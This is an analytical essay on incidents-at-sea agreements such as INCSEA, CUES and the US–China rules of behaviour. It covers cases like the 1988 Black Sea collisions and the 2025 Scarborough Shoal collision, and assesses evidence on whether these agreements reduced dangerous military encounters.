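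Since then the sessions have been regular. A working group met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026, and another working group meeting and the annual session took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reports that the delegations reviewed how the two sides had followed the rules of behaviour over the past year and agreed on an agenda for 2027. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state and rely on a navy statement that calls the discussions "candid, practical and constructive" but names no incidents, so outsiders can't tell whether a complaint made at these meetings changes anything.

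The two militaries have been negotiating a separate memorandum on crisis communication. They agreed in September 2026 to sign it as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). By mid-November, disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the work, according to Церковный (2026) in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, citing the South China Morning Post.

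The American talks with Russia are in worse shape. The two navies met every year from 2016 to 2019, skipped 2020 because of the pandemic and met again in Moscow on 25 May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *INCSEA 2018 Statement*, 2018; U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021). Seven weeks before that meeting, Admiral Michael Gilday, then head of the US Navy, said he was open to updating the agreement (Kirsanov, *The US Navy is ready to discuss updating the agreement*, 2021).

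Neither navy appears to have announced a review since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. They may have met privately, but they used to publicise these meetings, so the silence suggests the reviews have lapsed. In February 2026 the two governments agreed to restore a high-level military channel that had been out of use since autumn 2021, according to gCaptain (2026). It connects the American commander in Europe with the chief of the Russian General Staff. The two officers could use it in a crisis but are unlikely to use it to review a year's worth of close passes.

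Norway, a NATO member, has kept talking to Russia during the war in Ukraine under a similar agreement signed in 1990. Military experts from the two countries discussed the agreement in Moscow in December 2025, and the Norwegian armed forces planned another meeting for November or December 2026, according to Interfax's *Норвегия планирует до конца года провести переговоры с Россией по безопасности* (2026).

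Denmark has no such agreement. In October 2026 the Russian embassy in Copenhagen said the Danes had ignored repeated offers of one, according to Kommersant's *Россия призвала Данию к соглашению о предотвращении военных инцидентов в Балтике* (2026). The embassy was commenting on a recent encounter in which a Russian corvette fired warning flares when a Danish helicopter came close. Without an agreement, the two sides have no fixed date for comparing accounts of the encounter.

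## Which ships, waters and forces the rules cover

An incidents agreement may not cover an encounter between countries that have signed it, depending on where they meet and what kind of ships they send.

| | INCSEA | CUES |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding treaty between two governments | Voluntary, open to any navy |
| Waters | Beyond the territorial sea | No stated limit |
| Submarines | Only on the surface | Included |
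| Aircraft | Crewed military aircraft | Naval aircraft, including crewless ones |
| Merchant and fishing vessels | Protected since 1973, with no duties of their own | Not covered |
| Coast guards | American ships covered, Russian ones apparently not | Not covered unless a country opts in |

INCSEA applies beyond the territorial sea, the belt of water up to 12 nautical miles wide over which a coastal state has sovereignty. Under the U.S. Navy's instruction, American Coast Guard, Army and Air Force units must also follow the agreement, even when they serve under NATO command. The only Russian ships the instruction lists as bound are naval ships and naval auxiliaries, including electronic spy ships. An American coast guard cutter may therefore have duties towards a Russian border patrol ship that the Russian ship doesn't have in return.

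The American military also charters ordinary cargo ships without marking them. A Russian captain can't tell them from other merchant ships, but he doesn't need to, because the 1973 protocol forbids him to harass either kind. The protocol requires nothing of the merchant crew in return, not even the use of signals. That suits a cargo ship whose crew wants to be left alone, but it would work badly for a fishing boat sent to get in a warship's way, because the rule would protect the boat without restraining it.

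INCSEA leaves out submerged submarines, presumably because neither navy would agree to reveal where its submarines were. CUES covers submarines and doesn't exclude submerged ones, but a submerged crew can't answer a call on VHF radio, so the broader wording probably adds little.

CUES is limited to unplanned encounters, which it defines as those in which naval units of two countries "meet casually or unexpectedly". On a strict reading, the Yancheng's pursuit of the Fort Worth in 2015 was neither casual nor unexpected for the Chinese crew, but both ships reportedly followed the code anyway.

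### What a binding agreement changes

No foreign court can try a captain for breaking INCSEA or CUES, because warships have sovereign immunity and only their own country has jurisdiction over them. A binding agreement matters mainly in dealings between governments.

A government that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong against the other party, which can demand that it stop. The legal advice that saved the 1980 review relied on this principle. A navy that ignores CUES only goes back on an endorsement. CUES is also easier to leave, because a navy can stop using it overnight without telling anybody, whereas INCSEA requires six months' written notice.

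For an individual captain, the difference may be small. The U.S. Navy orders its crews to comply strictly with INCSEA, and it can order them to use CUES as well. A captain who disobeys either order has to answer to his own superiors. CUES also leaves COLREGS in force, so deliberately ramming a ship on the high seas is still unlawful.

Voluntary codes are easier to agree on, since naval chiefs can approve one by a vote. An analyst quoted by Marine Link in 2014 thought the lack of "legal teeth" would give China and other countries more flexibility. But that flexibility also lets a government decide after an incident that the code didn't apply.

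### The Black Sea, February 1988

Although INCSEA was binding, it did not help when American and Soviet warships met inside the territorial sea. Ships may cross another country's territorial sea under a right called innocent passage, provided they do nothing to harm that country's peace, good order or security. The two governments disagreed about how far this right extended to warships.

Soviet rules of April 1983 allowed foreign warships to pass through Soviet territorial waters only on certain routes in the Baltic, the Sea of Okhotsk and the Sea of Japan. They set no routes in the Black Sea. The United States considered these limits unlawful and deliberately sent warships through, reasoning that a country that stops using a right may lose it.

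*Diplomacy at Sea* (Aceves, 1993) describes how these encounters became rougher. In August 1979 Soviet warplanes made more than thirty mock missile attacks on two American destroyers in the Black Sea. In February 1984 Soviet aircraft fired cannon rounds into the wake of another destroyer. In March 1986 the cruiser Yorktown and the destroyer Caron passed within six miles of the Crimean coast. Admiral Chernavin, then head of the Soviet Navy, later suggested that his forces might have attacked if the ships had stayed longer.

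The same two ships came back on 12 February 1988. At 9:46 a.m. a Soviet frigate radioed the Caron that Soviet ships had orders to prevent violations of their waters, and that the "extreme measure is to strike your ship with one of ours". The Caron replied that it was engaged in innocent passage. At 10:02 a smaller Soviet frigate hit the Caron near the stern and scraped its paint.

A minute later the frigate Bezzavetnyi, which had warned the Yorktown at 9:56, came within fifty feet of the cruiser and turned into it. The collision tore off one of the Soviet ship's anchors and disabled two of the Yorktown's Harpoon anti-ship missiles. The Bezzavetnyi threatened by radio to strike again, but stayed about 300 yards away. The American ships carried on, and the Caron moved closer to the coast, to 7.5 nautical miles, before it left Soviet waters at 11:50.

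Nobody seems to have mistaken the collisions for the start of a battle. Soviet officers later said they had not thought of using weapons, and remembered American sailors waving and taking pictures. The radio warnings probably helped by telling the Americans to expect a collision. But the Caron's first report quoted a shorter warning, "I am authorized to strike", which an officer could easily have taken as a threat to open fire.

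The CIA thought Soviet political leaders had almost certainly approved the challenge and perhaps saw minor collisions as a firm but measured response. The captains in 1967 had not known each other's orders, but in 1988 each side had told the other what it meant to do, so a better way of reading intent would not have prevented the collisions.

The Caron reported the collision as an "IncSea violation". But ships need the right of innocent passage only inside territorial waters, so by claiming it the Americans implied that they were outside the area INCSEA covered. The two navies still discussed the operations at that summer's review.

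### The joint interpretation of 1989

The legal dispute arose partly from a difference between the English and Russian texts of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 22 allows coastal states to confine foreign ships to chosen sea lanes. The English text allows this "where necessary having regard to the safety of navigation". The State Department found that the Russian text allows it "in the event of necessity and with regard to the safety of navigation", which leaves room for other kinds of necessity, such as national security. Both versions are official, so each government could cite the convention in good faith.

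The Soviets also accused the American ships of spying, and passage is not innocent if a ship collects information to the detriment of the coastal state's defence. Unidentified Pentagon officials said intelligence was one purpose of the 1988 operation, although the US government denied it. Admiral Crowe told a Senate committee that a ship could gather intelligence along the way but could not do anything unusual to get it. A Soviet captain would have struggled to make that distinction from outside the ship.

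On 23 September 1989 James Baker, the US Secretary of State, and Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, signed a joint interpretation of the rules on innocent passage in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. They agreed that warships have the right of innocent passage without giving notice or asking permission, even where the coastal state has set no sea lanes. If a coastal state doubts that a ship's passage is innocent, it must tell the ship why and give it a chance to explain or correct its conduct. If a warship breaks the rules and ignores a request to stop, the coastal state may order it out, and the ship must leave immediately.

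This changed what a captain could object to. In 1988 the crews of the Soviet frigates told the Americans to leave because they were in Soviet waters. After 1989 a Soviet captain had to state a complaint about something the foreign ship was doing before ordering it to leave.

Both sides made concessions. The Soviet Union rewrote its rules, and the United States told its embassies that it no longer had reason to send warships through Soviet waters to assert the right of passage. Aceves reports no further American incursions after the signing. The State Department believed the Soviets had negotiated seriously only because of the 1988 operation. That view is uncomfortable for anyone trying to prevent collisions, but the department was also defending its own policy.

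The 1989 joint interpretation couldn't settle whether Crimea's coast was Russian or Ukrainian. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and the British destroyers Dragon and Defender passed within 12 nautical miles of it in 2020 and 2021. *Controversial Innocent Passages in the Black Sea, 1982*, a thesis on these voyages, finds a pattern of escalation similar to the one in the 1980s. Britain was not a party to the joint interpretation and regards the waters as Ukrainian, so it would not accept that Russia had a coastal state's right to question its ships there.

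### Land, territorial waters and other NATO countries

The American and Soviet militaries had also been working on a separate agreement for places INCSEA didn't cover. In 1987 Crowe proposed a forum like INCSEA's to discuss confrontations over land and territorial waters. A joint working group met six times between October 1988 and May 1989, and the military chiefs signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities that June. The U.S. Navy dates the signing to 12 June, but Aceves dates it to 1 June.

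The agreement has rules on lasers, interference with command networks, and troops, ships or aircraft that enter the other side's territory by accident or in distress. It also lets the two sides designate "Special Caution Areas", where their forces must stay in contact and avoid dangerously hampering each other. A Joint Military Commission oversees compliance.

Yet it would have done little to settle the Black Sea dispute, because Article VIII leaves each side's navigation rights unchanged and the two governments disagreed about what those rights were. They needed the separate talks on innocent passage to resolve that disagreement.

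Neither agreement protected other countries' ships. Britain had no incidents agreement with Moscow until 1986, sixteen years after the Ark Royal collision. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO countries with such agreements. West Germany signed in 1988, France and Italy in 1989, and Canada in 1991. Turkey signed in 2004, but its agreement took effect only in 2008.

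Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are not on the list. If a Russian ship met a NATO formation in the Baltic, an agreement could therefore cover its encounter with the German frigate but not with the Polish one. COLREGS would apply to both encounters, but the bans on gestures might not.

### The United States, China and the South China Sea

In November 2014 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum on "rules of behavior" for meetings at sea and in the air. The US Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) refers to COLREGS, CUES and the MMCA as foundations. Like CUES, the memorandum is voluntary.

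Zlomek (2021), in *The Siren's Song of Coast Guard Behavioral Norms in the Western Pacific*, points out that the rules' drafters set aside the most contentious question, military activity in the exclusive economic zone (the waters up to 200 nautical miles from a coast, where the coastal state controls fishing and other resources). Each government kept its own view. The two sides also keep their consultations about the rules confidential. Zlomek, a US Coast Guard captain, thinks this confidentiality was essential to getting China's agreement but makes it harder for other countries in the region to learn from the rules.

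The US Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015) added an annex on encounters between aircraft, fourteen years after the EP-3 collision off Hainan. Mark Valencia, a scholar affiliated with a research institute in Haikou, criticised the annex in The Diplomat that October. Pilots should follow its rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". A pilot ordered to drive off a surveillance plane could use that clause to excuse almost any close pass.

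The annex also directs each side not to interfere with activities in the other's declared warning areas, but the same sentence affirms that military aircraft always have freedom of overflight. If an American plane entered a Chinese warning area, both governments could claim the text supported them.

Valencia fairly called the whole memorandum an "agreement to disagree", but he also mentions reports that China had held up the annex by demanding an end to American surveillance off its coast. If those reports are right, vague wording let the two sides agree on a few precautions while they kept arguing about the flights. Unlike the 1989 interpretation, it did not settle the underlying dispute.

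CUES left unclear where it applied. China did not expressly confirm that it would observe the code in the South China Sea until September 2016, according to The Maritime Executive's *ASEAN, China Agree on Unplanned Encounters Code* (2016). On 7 September, the leaders of China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued a joint statement on applying it there. *The 19th China-ASEAN Summit Issues Joint Statement* (2016), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes guidelines for "naval ships and naval aircrafts", so the leaders clarified where the code applied but did not extend it to other kinds of ship.

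### Coast guards and fishing militias

Coast guards are a large omission because, as Ton points out, civilian patrol ships are often involved in incidents. Zlomek explains that only navies can join the symposium that wrote CUES, and no coast guard representatives took part in the negotiations. Most of the governments involved, including China's, regard their coast guard ships as law-enforcement vessels.

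In March 2009 five Chinese vessels harassed the American surveillance ship Impeccable more than 75 nautical miles off Hainan. One was a naval intelligence ship, two belonged to law-enforcement agencies and two were fishing boats. If CUES had existed then, it would have covered only the naval ship of the five.

Fishing boats are especially hard to classify because China has a maritime militia, whose crews may fish for a living but can also support the armed forces. An official Chinese description of the armed forces includes the militia, but ordinary fishing boats don't carry the external identifying marks that a warship must have. A foreign captain would have to prove that the armed forces controlled the boat, which is hardly possible from the bridge.

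Malaysia's navy chief called for the code to include other maritime agencies, according to The Diplomat's *Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea*. The ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting's *2017 Concept Paper on the Guidelines for Maritime Interaction* proposed guidelines as an "initial framework" for dealing with those agencies, but only naval ships and aircraft were to observe them. The ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (2019) adopted the guidelines in Bangkok. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised to develop coast guard rules like those in the American–Chinese memorandum, but six years later Zlomek found that no such rules had appeared.

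Zlomek argues that China could apply the memorandum to its coast guard. The text covers "military vessels", and in July 2018 China moved its coast guard into a force under the Central Military Commission, which commands the country's armed forces. The United States already applies the memorandum and CUES voluntarily to its own coast guard in the region. Zlomek's argument is a good answer to the claim that the Chinese coast guard is merely a civilian agency. But because the memorandum is voluntary, China can accept that its coast guard ships are military vessels and still decline to use the rules. Zlomek wonders whether Beijing prefers its coast guard to be unpredictable.

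A ship's size is a poor guide to whether CUES covers it. China's two largest cutters displace more than 10,000 tons and carry 76mm guns. They are bigger than the US Navy's Ticonderoga-class cruisers, but under China's position, the code does not cover them.

A collision near Scarborough Shoal on 11 August 2025 shows how a naval ship can also end up in an encounter that CUES doesn't cover. The Chinese coast guard cutter 3104 was chasing the Philippine coast guard ship Suluan and had deployed its water cannon. The Chinese destroyer Guilin tried to cut the Suluan off by crossing at high speed from its right. The Suluan accelerated out of the way, leaving the destroyer directly in front of the cutter. The cutter hit the Guilin, crumpling about 30 feet of its own bow.

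CUES applies when naval units of different countries meet. The Guilin was a naval ship, but the Philippine ship belonged to a coast guard, and the two ships that collided were both Chinese. COLREGS still required all three crews to avoid a collision. Adding coast guards to CUES would not have been enough, since its list of actions to avoid doesn't specifically mention water cannon.

China did not acknowledge any casualties at the time. About a year later, the force that runs its coast guard honoured two men, aged 21 and 25, who died during an operation in the South China Sea on the day of the collision. The Maritime Executive's *After One Year, China Acknowledges Fatal South China Sea Collision* links their deaths to the collision, the only significant event known from that day.

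### The unfinished code of conduct

ASEAN and China have been negotiating a broader South China Sea code of conduct since 2005. In 2023 they agreed to finish by 2026, but missed that target. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN-China sea code still elusive despite earlier commitment to conclude by end-2026*, reports that they had provisionally agreed on about 80% of the code's paragraphs by mid-November.

That percentage overstates how close they are to agreement. According to ABC News' *China and ASEAN make progress on South China Sea pact* (2026), the remaining disputes concern which waters the code covers, how it defines sensitive terms and whether it is legally binding. Depending on how these disputes are settled, the agreed paragraphs may or may not apply to Scarborough Shoal.

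Incidents continued during the talks. On 18 September 2026, a Chinese coast guard ship and a Philippine fisheries bureau vessel collided near Sabina Shoal. The Philippine Coast Guard called it deliberate ramming, while the Chinese coast guard said the Philippine vessel had suddenly accelerated across the Chinese ship's bow, according to AsiaOne's *China vessel rams and damages Philippine boat on refuelling mission* (2026).

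The Philippine foreign secretary, Theresa Lazaro, thinks the code needs another five or six months of work. Singapore takes over ASEAN's chairmanship in 2027, and Lazaro expects it to complete the negotiations. A binding code could take longer to come into force because some ASEAN countries might have to ratify it. Aries Arugay, a researcher at the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, warns against accepting a weak text just to finish. He fears it could restrain the Philippines and other claimants without doing much to restrain China.

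## Whether the agreements reduced dangerous encounters

Supporters of INCSEA often say that incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. This figure is hard to trace, and other counts of Cold War incidents don't match it.

### From 100 incidents a year to 40

Pedrozo gives the figure in his 2012 article, citing a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral. Pedrozo doesn't explain who counted the incidents, what they counted as one, or which year had a hundred. He also writes that INCSEA "all but eliminated" unsafe flying and shiphandling between the two navies, which is hard to reconcile with forty incidents a year. He gets at least one date wrong, placing the Walker's collisions two weeks before 25 May 1968, when a Soviet bomber making close passes of the carrier Essex crashed, killing the bomber's whole crew. The collisions had happened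 a year earlier.

Winkler's lists of incidents are a better starting point because he describes individual cases. His *Incidents at Sea* lists some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972, about nine a year. Bowers (2018), in *Escalation at Sea*, used the list in an earlier book by Winkler to count 422 acts between 1950 and 1984 that at least one side thought went beyond peaceful operations, about twelve a year. So whoever counted 100 a year either used a much looser definition or had access to many incidents that Winkler left out.

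The Chinese translation of Bowers's article includes a breakdown of the 422:

| Type of incident, 1950–1984 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous manoeuvres | 135 | 32% |
| Harassment | 130 | 31% |
| Aiming weapons or tracking with fire-control radar | 109 | 26% |
| Collisions and shouldering | 17 | 4% |
| Deaths | 1 | under 1% |
| Other | 30 | 7% |

The breakdown doesn't give yearly totals, but if Winkler's two lists match, a rough subtraction puts about 170 of the 422 incidents after INCSEA, or 14 a year, compared with nine a year before it. This isn't good evidence that the agreement made things worse, because the two books may count incidents differently, and after 1972 the US Navy had a new reason to record incidents, as evidence for the annual review. But the lists also don't confirm Winkler's own statement, given without numbers, that incidents "dropped off substantially" in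 INCSEA's first decade.

### What else could explain a fall

Suppose that incidents did become rarer after 1972. INCSEA would still have to share the credit with several other changes.

The number of incidents was already rising and falling before INCSEA. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, a study for the US National Defense University, describe a marked downturn from late 1968 through 1969. Incidents increased again in 1970, the year of Okean 70, a Soviet exercise involving more than 200 ships. Comparing a bad year like 1970 with a quieter one after the agreement would therefore exaggerate the agreement's effect. The earlier downturn doesn't count entirely against INCSEA, though, because Redden and Saunders think it was partly a response to American statements of concern. Complaining may have helped even before the two navies had a procedure for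 it.

Relations between the two governments were also improving. They signed INCSEA at the same summit as their first agreements limiting nuclear weapons, and a Soviet captain in 1973 might have behaved better because Moscow wanted him to. The period after the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, when relations worsened again, helps separate the two causes. Soviet ships and aircraft did harass the Harlan County the following spring. But Winkler's "first decade" of fewer incidents runs to 1982, more than two years after the invasion. He also reports that John Lehman, the Secretary of the Navy, told reporters in 1983 that the agreement had "worked very well". If good relations had been the only cause, the old level of harassment should have returned by then. This is modest evidence for INCSEA, since Lehman was describing his own navy's programme and neither man gave a count.

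Spy satellites are a weaker explanation. In the 1950s American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to photograph bases and record radar signals. By one account that Redden and Saunders cite, more than 200 American airmen were lost in air incidents between 1945 and 1960. Satellites and the end of the overflights made such incidents less severe. But that change had largely happened by the early 1960s, so it can't explain an improvement that began in 1972.

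The Soviet navy was growing and sailing further from home, which gave the two fleets more chances to meet and probably made incidents more likely. If incidents fell anyway, captains must have been behaving better when they met. Some of that improvement could have come from experience, since the young Soviet officers whose shiphandling worried their superiors in 1971 would have improved over the next few years with or without new rules.

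The Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 was an early test of INCSEA. The United States and the Soviet Union supported opposite sides and had nearly 150 warships between them in the eastern Mediterranean. Pedrozo writes that there were no serious incidents between the two navies, "thanks in part to INCSEA". Their captains had been working under the rules for 17 months, and their admirals had gone over complaints together that May. But both governments also badly wanted to avoid a war with each other. The same concern had kept their navies from fighting in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, ten years before INCSEA. The lack of serious incidents in 1973 therefore doesn't show that the fleets would have clashed without the agreement.

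### Counting encounters since 2013

More recent counts describe their methods, but they show something different from what INCSEA set out to reduce.

In *Crowded Skies and Turbulent Seas* (War on the Rocks, 2021), former American officers Ralph Clem and Ray Finch describe the largest count of encounters. They found that NATO and Russian forces came near each other about 2,900 times between 2013 and 2020, or roughly once a day. The three-year average rose by more than 60% over the period. About 85% of the events were air intercepts, in which fighters take off to identify or escort another country's aircraft. Close to 40% were in and around the Baltic.

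They started from annual summaries published by the American, NATO and Russian militaries, then added details of individual events from news reports and official websites. They counted each fighter scramble as one event, and did the same for a bomber deployment lasting several days. They left out regularly scheduled exercises. Where the official figures had gaps, mostly before 2017, they estimated. They think any errors make their total too low. They also mention that NATO improved its radar coverage of the Baltic, so part of the increase could reflect better detection.

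Most of these events were probably harmless. Clem and Finch found detailed accounts of only about a fifth of them, and they don't estimate how many were dangerous. They also report that Russia counted more than 2,600 foreign intelligence missions near its borders in 2019 and 2020 but launched fighters only 491 times. Even if every launch was a response to one of those missions, more than four out of five passed without an interception.

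Foley (2021), in *Findings*, reports on a narrower dataset from Global Zero, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. It includes only publicly known encounters that carried a significant risk of escalation or of serious damage to relations. Of the incidents between Russia and NATO countries from 2014 to 2019, 70% were in the air and 44% were in the Baltic region. The yearly number rose until 2015, fell in 2016, then jumped in 2017 and stayed high. Foley acknowledges that some of the increase could come from better reporting, because far more flight-tracking and social media accounts were available by the end of the period. Her team also tried to score each incident for risk, but found this difficult to do consistently and published no scores.

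In November 2014 the European Leadership Network published a list of almost 40 incidents from the previous eight months, judging three of them high-risk and another eleven serious. Those fourteen make up about a third of the list. But journalists and defence ministries are more likely to publicise frightening encounters than routine ones, so the share among all encounters must be far lower.

The American government has published a count of risky encounters with Chinese forces, but not of ordinary ones. Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for Asia, said in October 2023 that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous ten.

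| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Total | Share judged dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowers, from Winkler's list | 1950–1984 | US–Soviet acts that one side thought went beyond peaceful operations | 422 | No separate figure |
| War on the Rocks | 2013–2020 | NATO and Russian forces coming near each other | About 2,900 | No estimate |
| Foley | 2014–2019 | Public NATO–Russian incidents with a significant risk | Charted by year | All, by definition |
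| European Leadership Network | March–October 2014 | Public incidents between Russia and Western countries | Almost 40 | About a third |
| Ratner | 2021–2023 | Chinese intercepts of American aircraft | More than 180 | All, by definition |

A test of an incidents agreement would ideally compare the share of encounters that were dangerous before and after it took effect. If meetings double and the dangerous share halves, the number of dangerous encounters stays the same, even though captains are generally behaving better. The rise in NATO–Russian meetings after 2013 shows that INCSEA couldn't keep the two sides apart, but it doesn't show that the agreement had stopped working, because none of these counts gives both the number of dangerous encounters and the total for a full set of encounters.

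### When the danger is deliberate

Rules and signals help most when neither captain wants a close call. Many recent encounters don't fit that description.

At the end of September 2018, the American destroyer Decatur sailed past reefs that China occupies in the Spratly Islands to challenge Chinese claims there. A Chinese destroyer told it to leave and then, according to the US Navy, came within 45 yards of its bow. The Decatur had to turn to avoid a collision. In June 2023, another Chinese destroyer crossed 150 yards ahead of the American destroyer Chung-Hoon. Canadian journalists on an accompanying frigate reported that the Chinese crew had radioed a warning to move or risk a collision.

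In both cases the Americans knew that the Chinese wanted them to leave, and the Chinese knew that the Americans meant to stay, so neither captain would have learned anything new from a better signal book. In *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* (Eurasia Review, 2018), Mark Valencia discusses the Decatur and accepts that such encounters "are not really 'unplanned'" and that rules alone won't prevent them.

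Redden and Saunders explain the tactic with the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance". A threat to ram a surveillance ship would be hard to believe, but a captain can try to drive the ship off by coming so close that an accident becomes possible. The other captain then has to choose between leaving and sharing the risk. The tactic works best for the side that minds an accident less. Redden and Saunders think Chinese officers saw the Americans as more worried about casualties. They quote one who told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety, "but we care about national security more".

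Better signals could even make it easier to pressure another ship by sailing close to it. If two crews can tell each other which way they are turning, an aggressive captain can come closer before a collision becomes likely. The signals help keep the sailors alive, but they don't remove the pressure on them.

INCSEA was written to deal with deliberate behaviour as well as accidents. In Bowers's breakdown, harassment and aiming or tracking account for 239 of the 422 incidents, or 57%, and very little of that can have been accidental. INCSEA banned threatening gestures and gave each navy a way to complain, and the signals came later. *Lessons of the Cold War in the Pacific*, a Wilson Center paper by Narushige Michishita and others, describes INCSEA as a successful "behavior modification regime", which fits an agreement aimed at conduct that officers could choose to change.

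An agreement's effect depends heavily on who chose the dangerous behaviour. If a captain is showing off, or has interpreted vague orders too eagerly, his superiors can use the agreement to restrain him. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Marine Link, thought in 2015 that CUES could do little more than avert accidents by "reckless or somewhat overly assertive navy captains". If the captain is carrying out his government's policy, a complaint goes back to the people who ordered the behaviour.

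What happened after November 2023 suggests that much of the Chinese behaviour was policy. Presidents Biden and Xi met that month, and American officials then reported a marked drop in risky intercepts, even though the rules for pilots hadn't changed. The simplest explanation is that Beijing had decided to improve relations and told its pilots to ease off, but Ratner's decision to publicise the intercepts a month before the meeting may have helped.

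A shared rule is still useful when a government breaks it on purpose, because it makes the breach easier to recognise. Without a rule, a pilot who passes 50 feet from a surveillance plane can claim that this is normal in his air force. If both governments have agreed on 500 feet, he has fewer innocent explanations. The crew of the surveillance plane can also infer that a pilot who breaks the rule in a familiar way, week after week, without firing, is probably harassing them and not starting a war.

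At sea, COLREGS already makes some breaches identifiable, as it did when the Chinese destroyer overtook the Chung-Hoon. The existing rules for aircraft are much vaguer, so a clear limit would expose more breaches in the air. But identifying a breach changes behaviour only if the other government minds the exposure. China usually answers that the American ship or aircraft shouldn't have been there, and it can keep saying so however clear the rule is.

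### Why Moscow agreed and Beijing might not

In 2012, Redden and Saunders found that China mostly lacked the reasons that had made the Soviet Union willing to restrain its navy.

| | Soviet Union, around 1970 | China, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of escalation | High, since a clash in one ocean could spread to another | Low, since leaders thought they could manage a clash |
| Surveillance | Each side watched the other, often close to its coast | Mostly American ships and aircraft near China |
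| Relations with Washington | Improving | Rivalry growing faster than cooperation |
| Effect on the navy's standing at home | Contact with the US Navy raised it | Confronting the US Navy raised it |
| Merchant shipping | Exposed to American monitoring | Vital to the economy, but not harassed by Americans |

They think fear of escalation was probably the most important Soviet motive, but admit that the evidence doesn't allow a precise ranking. The row on surveillance may be more useful for understanding China. By 1970 Soviet spy ships were working off both American coasts, where American captains could harass them, so each side had something to gain by leaving the other's spies alone. China had far fewer such missions to protect, so a promise of mutual restraint would have mostly benefited the Americans.

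Redden and Saunders expected some of this to change over the next 10 to 15 years, as China's navy grew and sailed further. That period is nearly over. China now has three aircraft carriers and exercises them well beyond its coast, as the radar dispute southeast of Okinawa in December 2025 showed, so it should have more reason to want safe conduct far from home. But Ratner counted risky intercepts from 2021 to 2023, when the Chinese navy was already much larger than in 2012. A bigger fleet has evidently not been enough to bring about that change, perhaps because American flights near China still matter more to Beijing than its own missions elsewhere.

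They also considered ways to give Beijing a Soviet-style incentive. Japan, for example, could treat Chinese survey ships in its exclusive economic zone the way China treats American ones. But the harsher versions would require Americans and their allies to harass ships themselves, which might win China's agreement but weaken the rules of safe conduct they wanted it to accept.

### The dispute over a US–China agreement

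Several Americans have nevertheless wanted an agreement like INCSEA with China. Admiral Timothy Keating told the Senate in 2007, at his hearing to take over Pacific Command, that the United States should negotiate one. After the harassment of the Impeccable in 2009, Hans Kristensen of FAS wrote that "an agreement to regulate military operations" was "long overdue". Other officers disagreed. Asked in 2011 whether such a deal was needed, Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, replied that the "rules of the road" already served as one.

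Pedrozo, who had advised American officials on the MMCA, wrote the fullest case against an agreement with China. One of his objections was that it would treat the two navies as equals and might help Chinese admirals win a bigger budget. At the time, in 2012, the US Navy had 102 large surface ships to China's 75, and eleven aircraft carriers to China's none. That objection is now out of date, because China built the larger fleet without an agreement, and the US Navy has to plan for that fleet with or without one.

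He also argued that INCSEA would not cover most of the harassment because, by his account, China's maritime survey and fisheries agencies were responsible for the overwhelming majority of it between 2005 and 2009. Civilian crews then took over much of it. In May 2009 two Chinese fishing boats came within ninety feet of the surveillance ship Victorious, whose unarmed crew sprayed them with a water hose. An agreement between navies wouldn't have covered those boats. A broader agreement could include the two countries' coast guards, which CUES does not, and make each government responsible for civilian boats acting on its orders. It would still be difficult to prove that a fishing boat had such orders.

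Pedrozo's strongest argument is about the law of the sea. He thinks INCSEA worked because Washington and Moscow both wanted their warships free to sail almost anywhere. But China wants foreign militaries to stop spying within 200 nautical miles of its coast. He feared that if the Americans accepted a stand-off distance from Chinese territory, Beijing would next press for fewer surveillance missions and finally for none.

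The American–Soviet record partly contradicts him. The two governments kept INCSEA going even though they disagreed for its first 17 years about the passage of warships through territorial waters. But that dispute concerned a narrow belt of water that INCSEA didn't cover, while the Chinese objection applies to the waters where most of the encounters take place. A US–China agreement would need a clause leaving each side's legal position unchanged, and even then the two navies would bring the same dispute to every annual meeting.

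Pedrozo's remaining objection was that another set of rules would be pointless because China already ignored the ones it had. He recommended an early version of CUES instead, along with COLREGS and the MMCA. China has since approved the final version of CUES and signed rules of behaviour with the United States, but the Decatur and Chung-Hoon encounters still happened. Pedrozo could take these encounters as proof that China doesn't keep its promises. Supporters of a treaty can answer that the newer texts are voluntary, so China never made a firm promise.

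Valencia argues for a binding agreement because INCSEA uses "shall", while the later American–Chinese texts use words like "should" and leave pilots to decide what counts as a safe distance. The Americans can therefore call an intercept unsafe while the Chinese call it professional, without either side breaking the text as it understands it. He also thinks negotiating firm obligations would force the two governments to discuss terms such as "due regard" and "peaceful purposes", which they interpret differently.

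Valencia doesn't expect his proposal to end the rivalry, only to make encounters rarer and less dangerous. His best precedent is the Black Sea dispute of 1988, where he credits discussions at the INCSEA review with starting the United States and the Soviet Union towards a compromise. The precedent is weak because the Soviet Union was ready to compromise by 1989. A government that wants to keep its options open will either refuse binding language such as "shall" or insist on making the obligation vague. Valencia's proposal would therefore work best as a test of Beijing's intentions. If Beijing accepted a precise and binding limit for aircraft, that would show a real interest in avoiding collisions, because it would be giving up a useful form of pressure.

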